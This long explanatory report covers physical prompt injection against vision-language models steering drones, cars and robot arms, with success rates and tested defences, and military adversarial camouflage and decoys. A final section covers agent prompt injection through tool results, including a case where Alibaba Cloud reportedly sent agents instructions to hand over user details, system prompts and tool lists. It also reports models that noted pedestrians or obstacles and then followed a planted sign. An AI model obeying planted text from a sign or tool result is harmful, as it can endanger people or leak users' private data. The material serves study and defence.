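An attack succeeded if the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The table also shows SceneTAP, an earlier method of misleading models with text, which Burbano and colleagues adapted to the three tasks. The last column gives the success rate on images that the team had not used when choosing the signs.

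| Task | Model | No attack | SceneTAP | CHAI | CHAI, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | GPT-4o | 0% | 6.3% | 68.1% | 71.4% |
| Landing | InternVL | 15.5% | 26.5% | 66.4% | 52.2% |
| Driving | GPT-4o | 6.2% | 55.7% | 81.8% | 81.9% |
| Driving | InternVL | 29.4% | 47.7% | 54.7% | 51.3% |
| Tracking | GPT-4o | 0% | 77.0% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Tracking | InternVL | 14.5% | 82.5% | 92.5% | 66.5% |

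The 95.5% rate for tracking is probably a few points too high. In their slides for the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) reported 91% for tracking on new images and 92% as the attack's highest rate overall.

The tracking result is also the least surprising of the three. People recognise police cars largely by the writing on them, so false lettering might fool a person too, although a person would probably notice that the cars in the pictures had no other police features. The study did not test human observers. The text in this task is a false label, which led the model to misidentify the car. The driving task is the clearest test of whether a model will follow instructions written on a sign.

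In that task GPT-4o did much worse under attack than InternVL, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. Burbano and colleagues think this is because GPT-4o reads text better. InternVL gave the attacker's answer in 54.7% of cases under attack, but it also did so in 29.4% of cases with no sign present, so the attack added only about 25 points. On InternVL, the attack's lead over SceneTAP was 7 points, which is smaller than the margin of about 13 points that the paper gives for each figure. On GPT-4o the lead is clear in all three tasks.

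The team also tested the landing task with a conventional adversarial patch, a printed pattern with no meaning to a human reader. A patch covering 5.5% of the picture succeeded 10% of the time, and one covering 64% succeeded 40% of the time. This suggests that the signs work through their meaning, but the patch test used a third model, LLaVA-v1.6, so its success rates aren't directly comparable to those for the signs.

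Most of these tests involved a decision about a single moment. In a further simulation, the drone flew its whole approach while the view changed with altitude, angle and light. It always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but a sign sent it to the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs, though the paper doesn't give the number of runs. This result answers the objection that a sign might work in a well-chosen picture but fail as the drone moves.

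### Recognising the danger and moving anyway

In one driving scene, GPT-4o at first chose to brake because of the traffic signal and the risk of a collision. With the attacker's sign in view, it chose to turn left through a crossing with people on it, even though its answers to the earlier questions still listed the pedestrians, the other vehicles and the traffic signals. It justified the turn as obeying the traffic signal, so it had apparently treated the planted sign as an official one.

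Similarly, when GPT-4o was guiding a small robotic car, it described the vehicle ahead, noted that moving forward could cause a collision, and then directed the car forward because of the sign.

Burbano and colleagues conclude that these models put text ahead of safety. Their examples show that this can happen, and they rule out the simplest explanation, that the sign distracted the model from the people. But they don't count how often a model mentioned a danger and then ignored it. A model's written reasons may also not accurately describe how it reached its answer.

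In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) placed a printed note on a table where a robot arm was supposed to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets. They photographed the table and asked three models what the arm should do. Across 20 misleading notes, the models mentioned the note in 99.9% of successful attacks. A harmless note never produced the attacker's result, so the presence of writing alone wasn't the cause.

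Each model's success rate is therefore roughly the share of trials in which it mentioned the note, multiplied by the share of those in which it obeyed.

| Model | Mentioned the note | Obeyed, if mentioned | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% |

GPT-4o mentioned the notes less often than Gemini but was more likely to follow those it mentioned, so their scores were similar. This matters to buyers because a model that is safe only when it misses a note may become less safe with a better camera. Notes that merely labelled a place never worked, while those that claimed official authority succeeded in more than half of the trials on GPT-4o and Gemini.

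The study's 5,670 trials were 567 distinct tests, each run ten times. The arm never moved, because the researchers scored only the models' written plans.

### The trial on a robotic car

Burbano and colleagues' robotic car had a front camera and took commands from one of the two models. The researchers put a second robotic car in its path, so the right command was to stop. They fixed printed signs to the second car or to something beside it, and varied the lighting and positions.

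GPT-4o gave the command to go forward in 87.8% of cases with the sign on the other vehicle and 92.5% with the sign alongside it, compared with 4.3% with no sign. For InternVL, the rates were 54.3% and 42.1%, compared with 17.4% with no sign. The signs evidently still worked after being printed and photographed, unlike many of the altered stop signs in earlier research.

The percentages measure how often the model gave an unsafe command, and the paper doesn't say how many times the car hit anything. It describes taking photographs from the car and recording the model's answer to each. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* says the car drove itself through the corridors of an engineering building, and lists crashing into another vehicle among the unsafe decisions. A command to drive into an obstacle is serious even without a crash, but the distinction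 matters if anything else on the vehicle could block the command.

The comparison without a sign is also slightly unfair, because the researchers removed the objects that had carried the signs. A blank or irrelevant sign would have been a better control, though Samarakoon and colleagues' results with a harmless note suggest using one would have made little difference.

Other teams have since reported successful attacks outside simulators. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, tested a weaker attacker than the CHAI study did, one who doesn't know what the user has asked the model to do. The attack still worked more than 80% of the time on a ground vehicle with a camera. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil in the Lens*, tested twelve models on pictures from smart glasses, which some blind people use to ask whether the way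 ahead is safe. The highest attack success rate was 96% in simulation but 60% in real settings. Simulator results may therefore overstate how well these attacks work on a street, though highest rates are a poor basis for comparison.

### An order from the operator

In the CHAI driving task, the models only had to say what the vehicle should do. They had no destination or order for the sign to contradict. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, argue that this tests whether text can deceive a model, and that the harder question is which one the model obeys when a sign conflicts with the user's instructions.

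Seven models received an explicit instruction and a picture with conflicting text added to it. Most of them read the text accurately and then ignored it. In one comparison, GPT-5 never followed misleading text, but it also followed helpful text, such as a warning, in only 3.7% of cases. A car that responded to text this way would be hard to hijack with a sign, but it would also ignore a real warning that a bridge was out.

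A clear order does not reliably protect against these attacks, however. Samarakoon and colleagues worded the arm's task in three ways, and the version that spelled out the sorting rule was the easiest to attack on all three models, apparently because the misleading notes could then rewrite that rule. On Gemini, the attack success rate rose from 21.3% with the simplest command to 41.2% with the rule spelled out.

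As with the medical chatbots, these rates come from models older than those now on sale. GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 date from 2024, and even Samarakoon and colleagues, writing in August 2026, used GPT-4o and a 2025 version of Gemini.

### What stands between the model and the road

The CHAI study did not use a full-size car or a real drone. Its vehicles also relied on the model alone, with no radar, map or automatic brake to check the model's decisions. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, an article for the car website The Drive, writes that a sign can get an AI past such redundant safety measures, but the experiments did not include any.

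Ismail asked the industry whether the attack would work today. In February 2026, an unnamed source inside a self-driving company, who had an interest in the answer, said that vision-language models had not yet been used as the sole control of a production car. Ling and colleagues independently wrote in January that such models were still too slow for safety-critical control and were mostly used to describe or explain the scene. Neither statement rules out that a model advises another system in some cars, or that one controls a car launched since then.

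Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, told Ismail that the attack would matter only if a car relied on a single such model for everything, and that "we don't see it as an issue". In its design, one component produces a plan, a second checks it and a third has an alternative ready. The company gave the example of braking, where the system follows the majority of the camera, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). Mobileye sells this design, and Ismail reports no test of it against written signs.

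The reasoning is persuasive for collisions. Radar doesn't process text, so the words on a sign can't make it miss an obstacle. In the corridor experiment, even a cheap distance sensor that could stop the car would probably have prevented a crash.

This argument is less persuasive for decisions that don't involve an obstacle. A car that turns the wrong way into an empty one-way street has nothing in front of it for the radar to detect, and a drone can follow the wrong car without hitting anything. The indoor drone that steers around people has the same limitation, since its controller changes only the path. If a sign had changed the goal, the controller would have taken the drone safely to the wrong place. Only a check against the purpose of the trip could catch that error, using a map, a fixed route or a person watching. Mobileye also compares signs with what other cars have done, and gives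 less weight to a new sign that they ignored. This would help once a sign has been up for some time, but it wouldn't protect the first cars to meet it.

Drones may be more exposed than cars. Burbano and colleagues justify using off-the-shelf models by saying that people can install them on commercial autonomous vehicles, but the source they cite is about PX4, an open autopilot used mainly on drones. An operator who connects a general-purpose model to such a drone may not add any independent check.

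Models built specially for driving have had less testing of this kind. *ReasonBreak* (2026) found that small changes to the written navigation commands given to Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model from Nvidia, could change both its reasoning and its planned path. An attacker would need access to the car's text inputs to do this, so the result doesn't show that a roadside sign would have the same effect.

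### Protections against false signs

Burbano and colleagues suggest three kinds of protection but test none of them. A filter could remove text from the picture or suspicious commands from the model's answer. Developers could train models to ignore commands in a scene. Existing mathematical guarantees against adversarial patches might extend to signs.

The group will study ways to authenticate written instructions and check them against the robot's mission, according to the university's announcement. In a revised version of the paper, the authors express doubts about authentication. It works where the set of trusted people is known, as in a household, but a car on a public road must also respond to strangers, such as a worker holding a sign at roadworks. The authors conclude that the machine has to judge whether an instruction suits its situation and task.

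Samarakoon and colleagues tested three simple defences on the robot arm. Covering all text in the picture before passing it to the model reduced the attack's success rate to zero on every model. Using a second call to the same model to check the plan against the original command reduced it to 4.1% on GPT-4o and 2.9% on Gemini. Warning the model to ignore writing in the scene reduced it to 0.3% on Gemini but only to 6.7% on GPT-4o. Covering the text didn't interfere with the arm's task, because sorting plastic fruit requires no reading, but on a road it would hide stop signs.

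Chang and colleagues measured how filtering out misleading text affects helpful text, though in image editing instead of driving. With no defence, GPT-4o followed helpful notices, such as copyright warnings, in 55.9% of cases. A filter that removed all suspicious text completely stopped the misleading instructions, but it also reduced obedience to the helpful ones to zero.

Their own defence calls the model three times. The first call transcribes any text in the picture, the second decides whether it is a legitimate constraint or an attempt to divert the task, and the third makes the plan. In the same test, misleading text diverted the protected model 1.1% of the time, and the model followed helpful text 99% of the time. The team also repeated the CHAI rooftop attack. An unprotected version of Qwen chose the roof with people on it, while the protected model compared the sign with the people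 in the picture and chose the other roof. In two edited street scenes, the protected model ignored an irrelevant advertisement and obeyed a road closure.

These single examples show that the method can work on a road or a roof, but not how often it does. Attackers would also now target the second call, because if it classifies a sign as legitimate, the third call ignores the user's instruction and plans from the sign alone. Three calls also take longer than one. If each took a second, a car at 30 miles per hour would travel about 40 metres before it had an answer.

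## Hiding military targets from image recognition

In the CHAI study, words on a sign sent drones to the wrong roof. Russian forces in Ukraine have instead used old tyres and paint to try to mislead drones and missiles. Photographs clearly show what they did, but there is weaker evidence of why they did it and hardly any of whether it worked.

Both armies want drones that can recognise targets themselves. These drones need fewer human operators and can keep working when the enemy jams their radio link, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). They also give the enemy a reason to interfere with the images the software receives.

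### Tyres on bombers

From about August 2023, satellite images showed tyres laid across the wings of Russian bombers. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* describes them on Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at Engels-2, an air base some 300 miles from Ukraine that Ukrainian drones had attacked many times. The War Zone argued that the tyres were more likely meant to confuse missiles that compare the view ahead with stored images of their targets than to serve as makeshift armour against drones, as some observers thought. Ukraine had acquired missiles with infrared cameras around that time, and radio jamming doesn't affect a camera.

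In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said during a public discussion of AI that with tyres on a plane's wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone reported this as confirmation of its theory, but she was quoted only on how tyres affect software, which the US military could have tested for itself. The quote contains no evidence of what the Russians intended, no error rate and no example of a missile that missed. Moore was also talking about vision models in general, and a missile that matches stored images may work differently from a model trained on thousands of examples.

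Her main point was that models need to be retrained quickly. If retraining takes six months, she said, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day and the effort is wasted. She wanted soldiers to be able to label new pictures themselves and use them to retrain a model.

### Striped trucks

In late May 2026, pictures appeared online of Russian supply trucks covered in bold black-and-white patterns. The outlet Defense Express reported on them on 30 May, according to Khomenko's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, identified at least two designs on two makes of heavy truck. One design had roughly straight stripes, another had swirling, leaf-like shapes, and both covered most of the vehicle, including the wheels. They resemble the "dazzle" paint that the artist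 Norman Wilkinson devised for British warships in 1917, which made it harder for a submarine's crew to judge a ship's course and speed but didn't hide the ship.

Good evidence suggests, but doesn't confirm, that the stripes are meant to confuse drones. Russian military bloggers who shared the pictures gave this explanation, according to *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), a France 24 article republished by Modern Ghana. One named the Hornet, an American-made drone that Ukraine uses against Russian supply routes. The bloggers don't speak for the Russian army, but the paint supports their explanation. White stripes make a dark green truck easier for a person to see, so the Russians were probably not trying to hide the trucks from people. The stripes are therefore a better example of a weakness specific to AI than an ordinary camouflage net is.

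The paint could work because a recognition model learns from labelled pictures, and most pictures of Russian trucks show them in their usual colours. In Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026), Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, says that dazzle paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer look like the images in the model's training data. Whoever paints the truck doesn't need to know anything about the drone's software, whereas researchers designed the altered stop signs of 2017 and 2018 against particular models.

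In *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), a note from his Radionavigation Laboratory, Humphreys says that a specific paint job "would have a brief shelf life". Ukrainian developers would have to retrain the model on thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles, after which the Russians could change the pattern and the cycle would start again. Chapple's *Zebra Trucks*, the Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty report in which Humphreys' remarks appeared, attributes this view to AI experts more generally. The experts base their prediction on how such models learn and give no measurement of how long a pattern has lasted.

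Retraining can also cause new errors. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, told France 24 that a model trained too aggressively on one pattern might flag a civilian vehicle with a similar logo. Newdick points out that the stripes also create a risk for the Russians, because developers could train a drone to hunt for a pattern that nothing else on the battlefield has.

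None of these accounts compares the losses of striped and plain trucks. One of the Russian bloggers thought the paint was unlikely to work against modern drones. Marijan said it would offer very little protection if a drone relied mainly on a thermal camera, which detects heat from the engine. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, was less certain, because some paint may reduce the heat a camera picks up. Even a comparison of losses could mislead. If commanders painted the trucks on the most dangerous roads first, striped trucks might suffer more losses even though the paint helped.

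### The person who approves the strike

Camouflage that fools the software may still fail because people take part in these attacks. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology platform, told Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty that drone strikes are "always authorized by a human". According to Euromaidan Press, the Hornet's software may pick out possible targets, but its operator can confirm or change them before the drone attacks. The Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) reports that remote operators still fly battlefield drones. An operator will still recognise a striped truck as a truck, and the stripes make it easier to notice.

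Newdick suggests that the Russians are trying to avoid detection earlier, while the drone is searching by itself. If the software passes over a striped truck, the requirement for human approval doesn't help, because the operator gets no target to approve. The operator may also miss the truck, since one person can supervise several Hornets at once and probably can't watch every video feed throughout.

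The objection is therefore strong when an operator watches the video continuously, but weak when software decides what the operator sees. Brave1 also has good reason to emphasise human control. Some experts have suggested that the Hornet can identify and strike targets by itself, in which case nobody could correct the software's mistakes.

### RAND's search for a hidden target

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, the most detailed study of whether such tricks would work in war, appeared several years before the striped trucks. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, conducted it for the US Department of Defense. Its latest references date from 2022, so the models they tested are now old.

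In the imagined conflict, the American side (Blue) is looking for a valuable object that belongs to an enemy (Red). Blue's cameras, ground-imaging radar, and radio intercept equipment collect more material than people can examine. AI systems therefore go through it, another program combines their findings, and people review anything that looks like the target.

Red can try to hide the object so that Blue's software misses it (a false negative), or set out decoys so that the software reports things that aren't there (false positives) and wastes the reviewers' time. The study covers only hiding.

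The team also assumed that Red couldn't alter the images inside Blue's computers. An enemy who had broken into the network could do much more damage in other ways than by changing pixels, so the realistic attacks are physical, using paint, stickers or reflective objects.

### What the attacker needs to know

The researchers began with a small experiment to test how much inside information helps an attacker. They trained a simple model to sort tiny pictures into ten kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and ships, and it classified 73% of unaltered pictures correctly. They then attacked it five times, varying what Red knew. When Red didn't have Blue's model, it trained a substitute and designed the attack against that.

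| What Red knows | Blue's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything about the model | 8% |
| Its training data and design | 10% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

There were ten equally common kinds of object, so random guessing would get 10% right. With full knowledge, Red reduced the accuracy of Blue's model to slightly below that. An attacker with no inside knowledge still reduced accuracy by 55 percentage points, compared with 65 for one with full knowledge.

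Zhang and colleagues list "high knowledge requirements" among the reasons such attacks are difficult in practice, and they recommend protecting training data and model parameters. But in their experiment, secrecy raised Blue's accuracy by only ten points. They acknowledge that this advantage was minor and suggest that the pictures were so alike that Red's substitute closely resembled Blue's model. A military model trained on unusual images might be harder to copy. But when they blurred Red's training pictures to imitate a different sensor, Blue's accuracy rose only from 18% to 20%.

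Two possible defences had serious drawbacks. Blue could split its training data among several models and keep some of them in reserve in case Red stole the one in use. But each model would learn from less data, and with three models, accuracy under the no-knowledge attack fell from 18% to between 10% and 12%. Scrambling the pictures before they reached the model made attacks much less effective but reduced ordinary accuracy by 20%.

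### A Jeep in the desert

For a more realistic test, the team drove a Jeep around a remote property in the high desert while a professional photographer filmed it with a drone from up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). In some runs the Jeep carried printed adversarial patches. The researchers designed these with full knowledge of the three detectors they were testing, so Red had every advantage except control over the weather and the camera.

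Patches added to images digitally cut detection to nearly zero on all three models. Printed patches were much less effective. From a height of about 100 feet (30 metres), they could make a detector mark the Jeep as two separate objects. Above roughly that height, the effect disappeared because the Jeep was too small in the picture for the patterns to show clearly.

This comparison best explains how the study could conclude, despite alarming laboratory figures, that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. The 8% and 18% figures come from an attacker who could change every pixel of a small picture after it was taken. The near-zero detection rate comes from patches that software pasted into an image. Both results show that the models had a weakness. To exploit it outdoors, Red needs a pattern that still works despite changing light,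 an unknown viewing angle and the limits of a distant camera, none of which Red controls. Attacks on traffic signs lost much of their effect in commercial cars for partly similar reasons.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that a patch might have to be as large as a football field to work at military distances. A patch that size would be conspicuous and could protect only something that rarely moved. They conclude that Red would often do better with cheaper, ordinary concealment.

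They also calculate what would happen if a patch on a moving vehicle somehow worked 99% of the time. At 30 video frames a second, the detector would still find the vehicle every 3.3 seconds on average, which they consider often enough for good software to follow it. The calculation assumes that errors in successive frames are independent. If errors come in clusters, as they do with a car camera, Blue might see nothing for much longer than 3.3 seconds. Even so, a vehicle that has to stay hidden for an hour could be seen at many points during that time.

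The desert trial is weak evidence for so broad a conclusion because it used one vehicle at one site, and the study describes the physical results in words and example pictures without giving a success rate. The detectors were also poor. None had a "Jeep" category, two were not designed for desert scenes, and one often labelled the Jeep a building even without a patch, although all three located it in most frames. The team didn't fly at military heights, so the football-field estimate is an extrapolation, though it fits the fact that a camera can't record details too small for its pixels.

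RAND had in mind surveillance aircraft looking from far away, whereas an attack drone flies towards its target. The patches failed mainly because of distance, which matters less as the drone approaches. A pattern that works at only one scale might still fail as the vehicle grows larger in the picture, but the Jeep trial didn't test an approaching drone. It also didn't test unfamiliar paint of the Russian kind, which doesn't depend on a pattern calculated for a particular model. The study is therefore reassuring only about calculated patterns viewed by distant surveillance aircraft, and it doesn't show whether the paint on the striped trucks works.

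### Radar and intercepted speech

Synthetic aperture radar builds a detailed image of the ground from radar echoes collected along an aircraft's flight path. It works at night and through vegetation. Red has to change the echoes to attack it, so the team simulated small metal reflectors, which appear as bright spots in the image.

The researchers' radar model scored 57 out of 100 on a standard measure of how well it finds vehicles and names them correctly. Its score fell to 32 when a reflector sat on each vehicle, but reflectors scattered at random made no difference. When the researchers retrained the model on images that included reflectors, its score rose to 56.

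That recovery is a measured example of what Humphreys predicted for dazzle paint, although only in simulation. Zhang and colleagues write that updating a model against a specific attack is often trivial once someone has spotted it. They expect countermeasures to take days or weeks to develop, and software updates to take hours. This is far more optimistic than Moore's example of six months. Humphreys' estimate of thousands of images suggests that the delay depends mostly on how quickly an army can collect and label pictures.

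All of these estimates count from when someone notices the attack. The time that takes is "highly variable", according to the study, and depends partly on luck and on how often people check the software's output. An attack that hides something is especially hard to notice, although photographs of the striped trucks were on social media within days.

The study found that AI added no practical weakness to radar. Transmitters that send false echoes might hide an object, but they would fool the radar itself and therefore the human analyst too. Red would gain nothing by designing signals that fooled only the software.

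For intercepted speech, the team tested software that identifies speakers by voice, using recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers. The software named the correct speaker 82% of the time. An adversarial attack, which adds calculated noise too faint for a listener to notice, reduced accuracy to 70%. Ordinary static reduced it to 56%, and lowering the recording's sampling rate reduced it to 32%. Making the recording quieter had little effect, reducing accuracy to 75%.

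Crude interference beat the sophisticated attack, which supports the study's general argument. The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because the sophisticated attack was built to fool software that turns speech into text, not software that recognises voices. It worked very well at its intended task. In one demonstration, the software transcribed a recording that sounded to people like "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward". But the attack required full knowledge of the model and failed when the researchers played it aloud into a microphone and sent it by radio.

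Zhang and colleagues are less reassuring about attacks on speech recognition than about attacks on image recognition. While they were working, another team published an attack on voice recognition that needed no inside knowledge of the system and succeeded 70% to 100% of the time when played through the air. Most such tests took place in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker beside the microphone, but Zhang and colleagues warn that these attacks may be close to practical use.

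### Decoys

The study doesn't examine decoys, so its main conclusion covers only half of Red's options. Decoys may be the easier half, because a decoy, like a false traffic sign, may only have to be detected once.

A decoy, however, gives people something to check, as a tumour added to a scan does. In RAND's scenario, a reviewer who looks closely at a dummy may recognise it, and Zhang and colleagues note that Blue can then use it as a training example. But too many false alarms could overwhelm the reviewers until Blue had to ignore its AI system. Enough decoys could therefore let real targets escape, which the patches could not do.

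Russia already uses decoys on a large scale. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) describes unarmed foam and wooden drones that fly alongside armed ones and look much like them on radar. He cites media reports that decoys made up half of the swarms launched at Ukraine. Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs at least several hundred thousand dollars, so a decoy that draws one is a good investment even though it does no damage. Ukraine has responded with cheaper interceptors, including a drone that costs about $2,500.

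None of this shows that the decoys fooled an AI system. Air defence crews also rely on radar, and a convincing echo would deceive a person just as well. Maurin, who fought at Pokrovsk in eastern Ukraine and founded a company that develops decoys, argues that armies should now aim their deceptions at the enemy's automated sensors and classifiers as well as at commanders. He says the effect on classifiers is a proposal, not something he observed. The deception he did observe worked on people, when a false radio call led Russian soldiers out of a bunker.

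Russia has also painted outlines of bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2. According to The War Zone, they were most likely meant to draw missiles away from the real aircraft, but that is an inference, and whether they worked is unknown. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, doubted in 2024 that simple dummies would work. He said an enemy with advanced algorithms would immediately discount an inflatable F-35 fighter, and that a useful decoy would also have to imitate a real aircraft's signature and daily routine.

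### Combining different sensors

Sensor fusion combines several kinds of sensor, so an attacker who defeats one still has to deal with the others. For example, a printed pattern that fools a camera doesn't change a radar echo. Zhang and colleagues consider sensor fusion one of Blue's best protections.

How well it works depends on how the system resolves disagreements between sensors. Suppose three sensors make independent errors, each missing a real target 10% of the time and mistaking a decoy for a target 10% of the time. Red then finds a way to fool one sensor every time. The table shows how often Red succeeds under three simple rules.

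| Sensors that must report a target | Real target stays hidden | Decoy accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 1% | 100% |
| Two of three | 19% | 19% |
| All three | 100% | 1% |

As with traffic signs, the rule that protects best against hiding is the worst against fakes. An army that expects both has to compromise or have people settle disagreements between sensors. If people settle them, Red may still benefit from attacking one sensor, because every disagreement takes up someone's time.

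Real sensors don't fail independently either. The study's example is an Uber test car that hit and killed a pedestrian walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Nobody had attacked the car, which had cameras, radar and lidar. In the last 5.6 seconds before impact, its software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times. Each time, it discarded its record of her movements, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. By the study's count, two of the three sensor systems failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too.

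Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend a system that keeps a continuous record of each object, even when its classification of the object changes. Uber later made a similar change, and US accident investigators reported that the new software would have prevented the collision. But the RAND team didn't build or test a fusion system for its own scenario. It bases its view that sensor fusion would probably defeat an attack on this accident and on the sound argument that three sensors are harder to fool than one.

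### SABER and the unanswered question

An attacker facing several sensors would have to combine several methods, and the US military knows little about how well that would work. Nathaniel Bastian, an army officer who manages research at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, said so in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). The agency has set up a programme called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness to find out. The programme's page, *SABER*, states that attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown".

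DARPA's position is compatible with RAND's. RAND found the danger smaller than academic papers suggest, at least for hiding objects. DARPA is describing the AI systems that the military uses, which RAND didn't test, and it includes poisoned training data and stolen models as well as altered objects. Both accept that laboratory results are a poor guide to the battlefield, but RAND treats this mainly as a reason for reassurance, while DARPA treats it as a reason to test. DARPA has an interest in stressing how little anyone knows, since it is launching a programme, but the tyres and striped trucks support its view, because even after years of war the public evidence doesn't show whether either one saved a single vehicle or aircraft.

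SABER aims to build a red team, a group that attacks a system to improve its security. The team will test self-driving ground vehicles and drones that the military could deploy within one to three years. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian criticises earlier work for focusing too much on the model. His team will also consider the surroundings, the sensors, and the links that carry data between them. This should provide evidence about whether attacks succeed against the whole system, which the Jeep trial did not measure. The tests may also cover other ways of misleading a drone, such as the written signs in the CHAI study.

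The plan allows four months for preparation, nine for exercises with ground vehicles and nine for exercises with drones, then a short final stage to record lessons. DARPA set a proposal deadline of 6 May 2025 and a length of 24 months, so on that schedule the programme can't finish before May 2027. In December 2026 it should still be running exercises, probably with drones if work began promptly. The agency's announcements and Bastian's interview describe the programme's aims but give no results, so they don't yet show whether RAND's reassurance holds for the vehicles and drones that soldiers will use.

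## AI agents redirected by the pages they read

Anyone who runs an AI agent can save the text it receives, whereas outsiders can rarely find out what a drone's software saw before it missed a target. On 1 December 2026 a developer published text showing that Alibaba Cloud, a large Chinese cloud computing provider, was sending its own instructions to AI agents that had made routine requests. The company confirmed this the next day and called it a defence against abuse.

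### The loop an agent runs

An AI agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it, called a harness. Suppose a user asks for a list of their company's servers and what each one costs. The harness sends the model that request, along with the developer's standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The model responds with an action, such as a command to run. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, which picks the next action. This loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or the harness ends the loop.

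The model only writes text, and the harness turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a file or a web page. The model's knowledge of the job is in the text it gets back each round, and after ten rounds most of that text may come from strangers. Salbego (2026), in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, lists support tickets and tool results among the places where an attacker can embed instructions, so even an error message can carry them.

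Developers mark which parts of a model's input come from the user and which from a tool, and they train models to treat the parts differently. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) therefore slightly overstates the problem when it says that nothing in the input marks one part as the developer's standing instructions. But a model respects these marks only because it has learned to, and it can fail to. *Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes ARTEX, a security-testing program whose model carried out a planted command even though the program explicitly labelled tool results as untrusted.

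Agents often need to act on the results they read, so a blanket rule against doing so would prevent them from completing many ordinary tasks. If a command fails because it lacks the name of a region, a good agent reads the error, adds the region and tries again. Someone who asks an agent to install a program from its web page wants the agent to follow the instructions there. The model therefore has to judge whether each instruction helps with the user's task or would replace it with a different one, often with little evidence beyond the wording.

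How much a stranger gains from a wrong judgement depends on what the user has allowed the agent to do.

| What the agent can do | What a stranger could gain |
|---|---|
| Read public pages and answer the user | A false answer |
| Also read the user's files or email | A false answer that draws on private details, so it is more convincing |
| Also send messages or data | A copy of the private material |
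| Also make payments or delete files | Money, or damage that is hard to undo |

The model makes the same mistake in every row. An agent limited to public pages can still mislead its user, but it can't leak a password it has never seen. An attacker can steal data only through an agent that can both read private material and send it out, as a useful office assistant usually can.

### What Alibaba Cloud sent

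Customers can manage their Alibaba Cloud servers by typing commands into an official tool. Alibaba Cloud's documentation recommends the tool for AI agents because they can write the commands and read the results directly. A developer who posts as ZengLeiPro on the Chinese forum V2EX had an AI agent using it. During the night before 1 December, after about an hour of normal use, requests to the compute, database, billing and identity services began to fail, although one route to stored files kept working.

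Some of the failed requests returned about seven kilobytes of English text addressed to the agent. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), Alibaba Cloud wanted the agent to send back the computer's login name, the email address attached to the owner's code, the public internet address and, for a rented machine, its provider and region. The company also wanted the agent's name and model, the location of the project's code, the task the agent was working on, the instructions and limits it had received, and the tools it could use. The developer pointed out that his queries needed none of this information.

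He then checked whether someone else could have inserted the text. He repeated the requests with a separate program that verified the server's certificate, a digital proof of its identity. The certificate was genuine, and his computer held no extra certificate that would have let an intruder rewrite the traffic. Cornelißen adds that the text came back even without an access key, but only when the request carried the exact label the official tool uses to identify itself. He ran all these checks on one machine, and another forum user couldn't reproduce the result, so the checks alone would have left some doubt about the source. The company's statement removed most of that doubt.

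ZengLeiPro supplied none of the data and never contacted the return address. The Hacker News found nothing to show that any agent had complied, and Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received anything. The case is good evidence that a company sent such instructions, but it doesn't show how often they work. It also doesn't show whether the developer's model would have resisted on its own, because the published accounts describe only what he refused to do. If another agent complied and then got its answer, its user may not have noticed.

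### The company's explanation

Alibaba Cloud replied on 2 December through its verified customer service account on Weibo, a Chinese social network. It said that one user's high-frequency calls through an AI agent had triggered a risk-control policy, which blocked the requests and returned a prompt asking about the task's environment. The company said the purpose was to distinguish suspicious automated traffic from ordinary use, and that it would use the data only for security.

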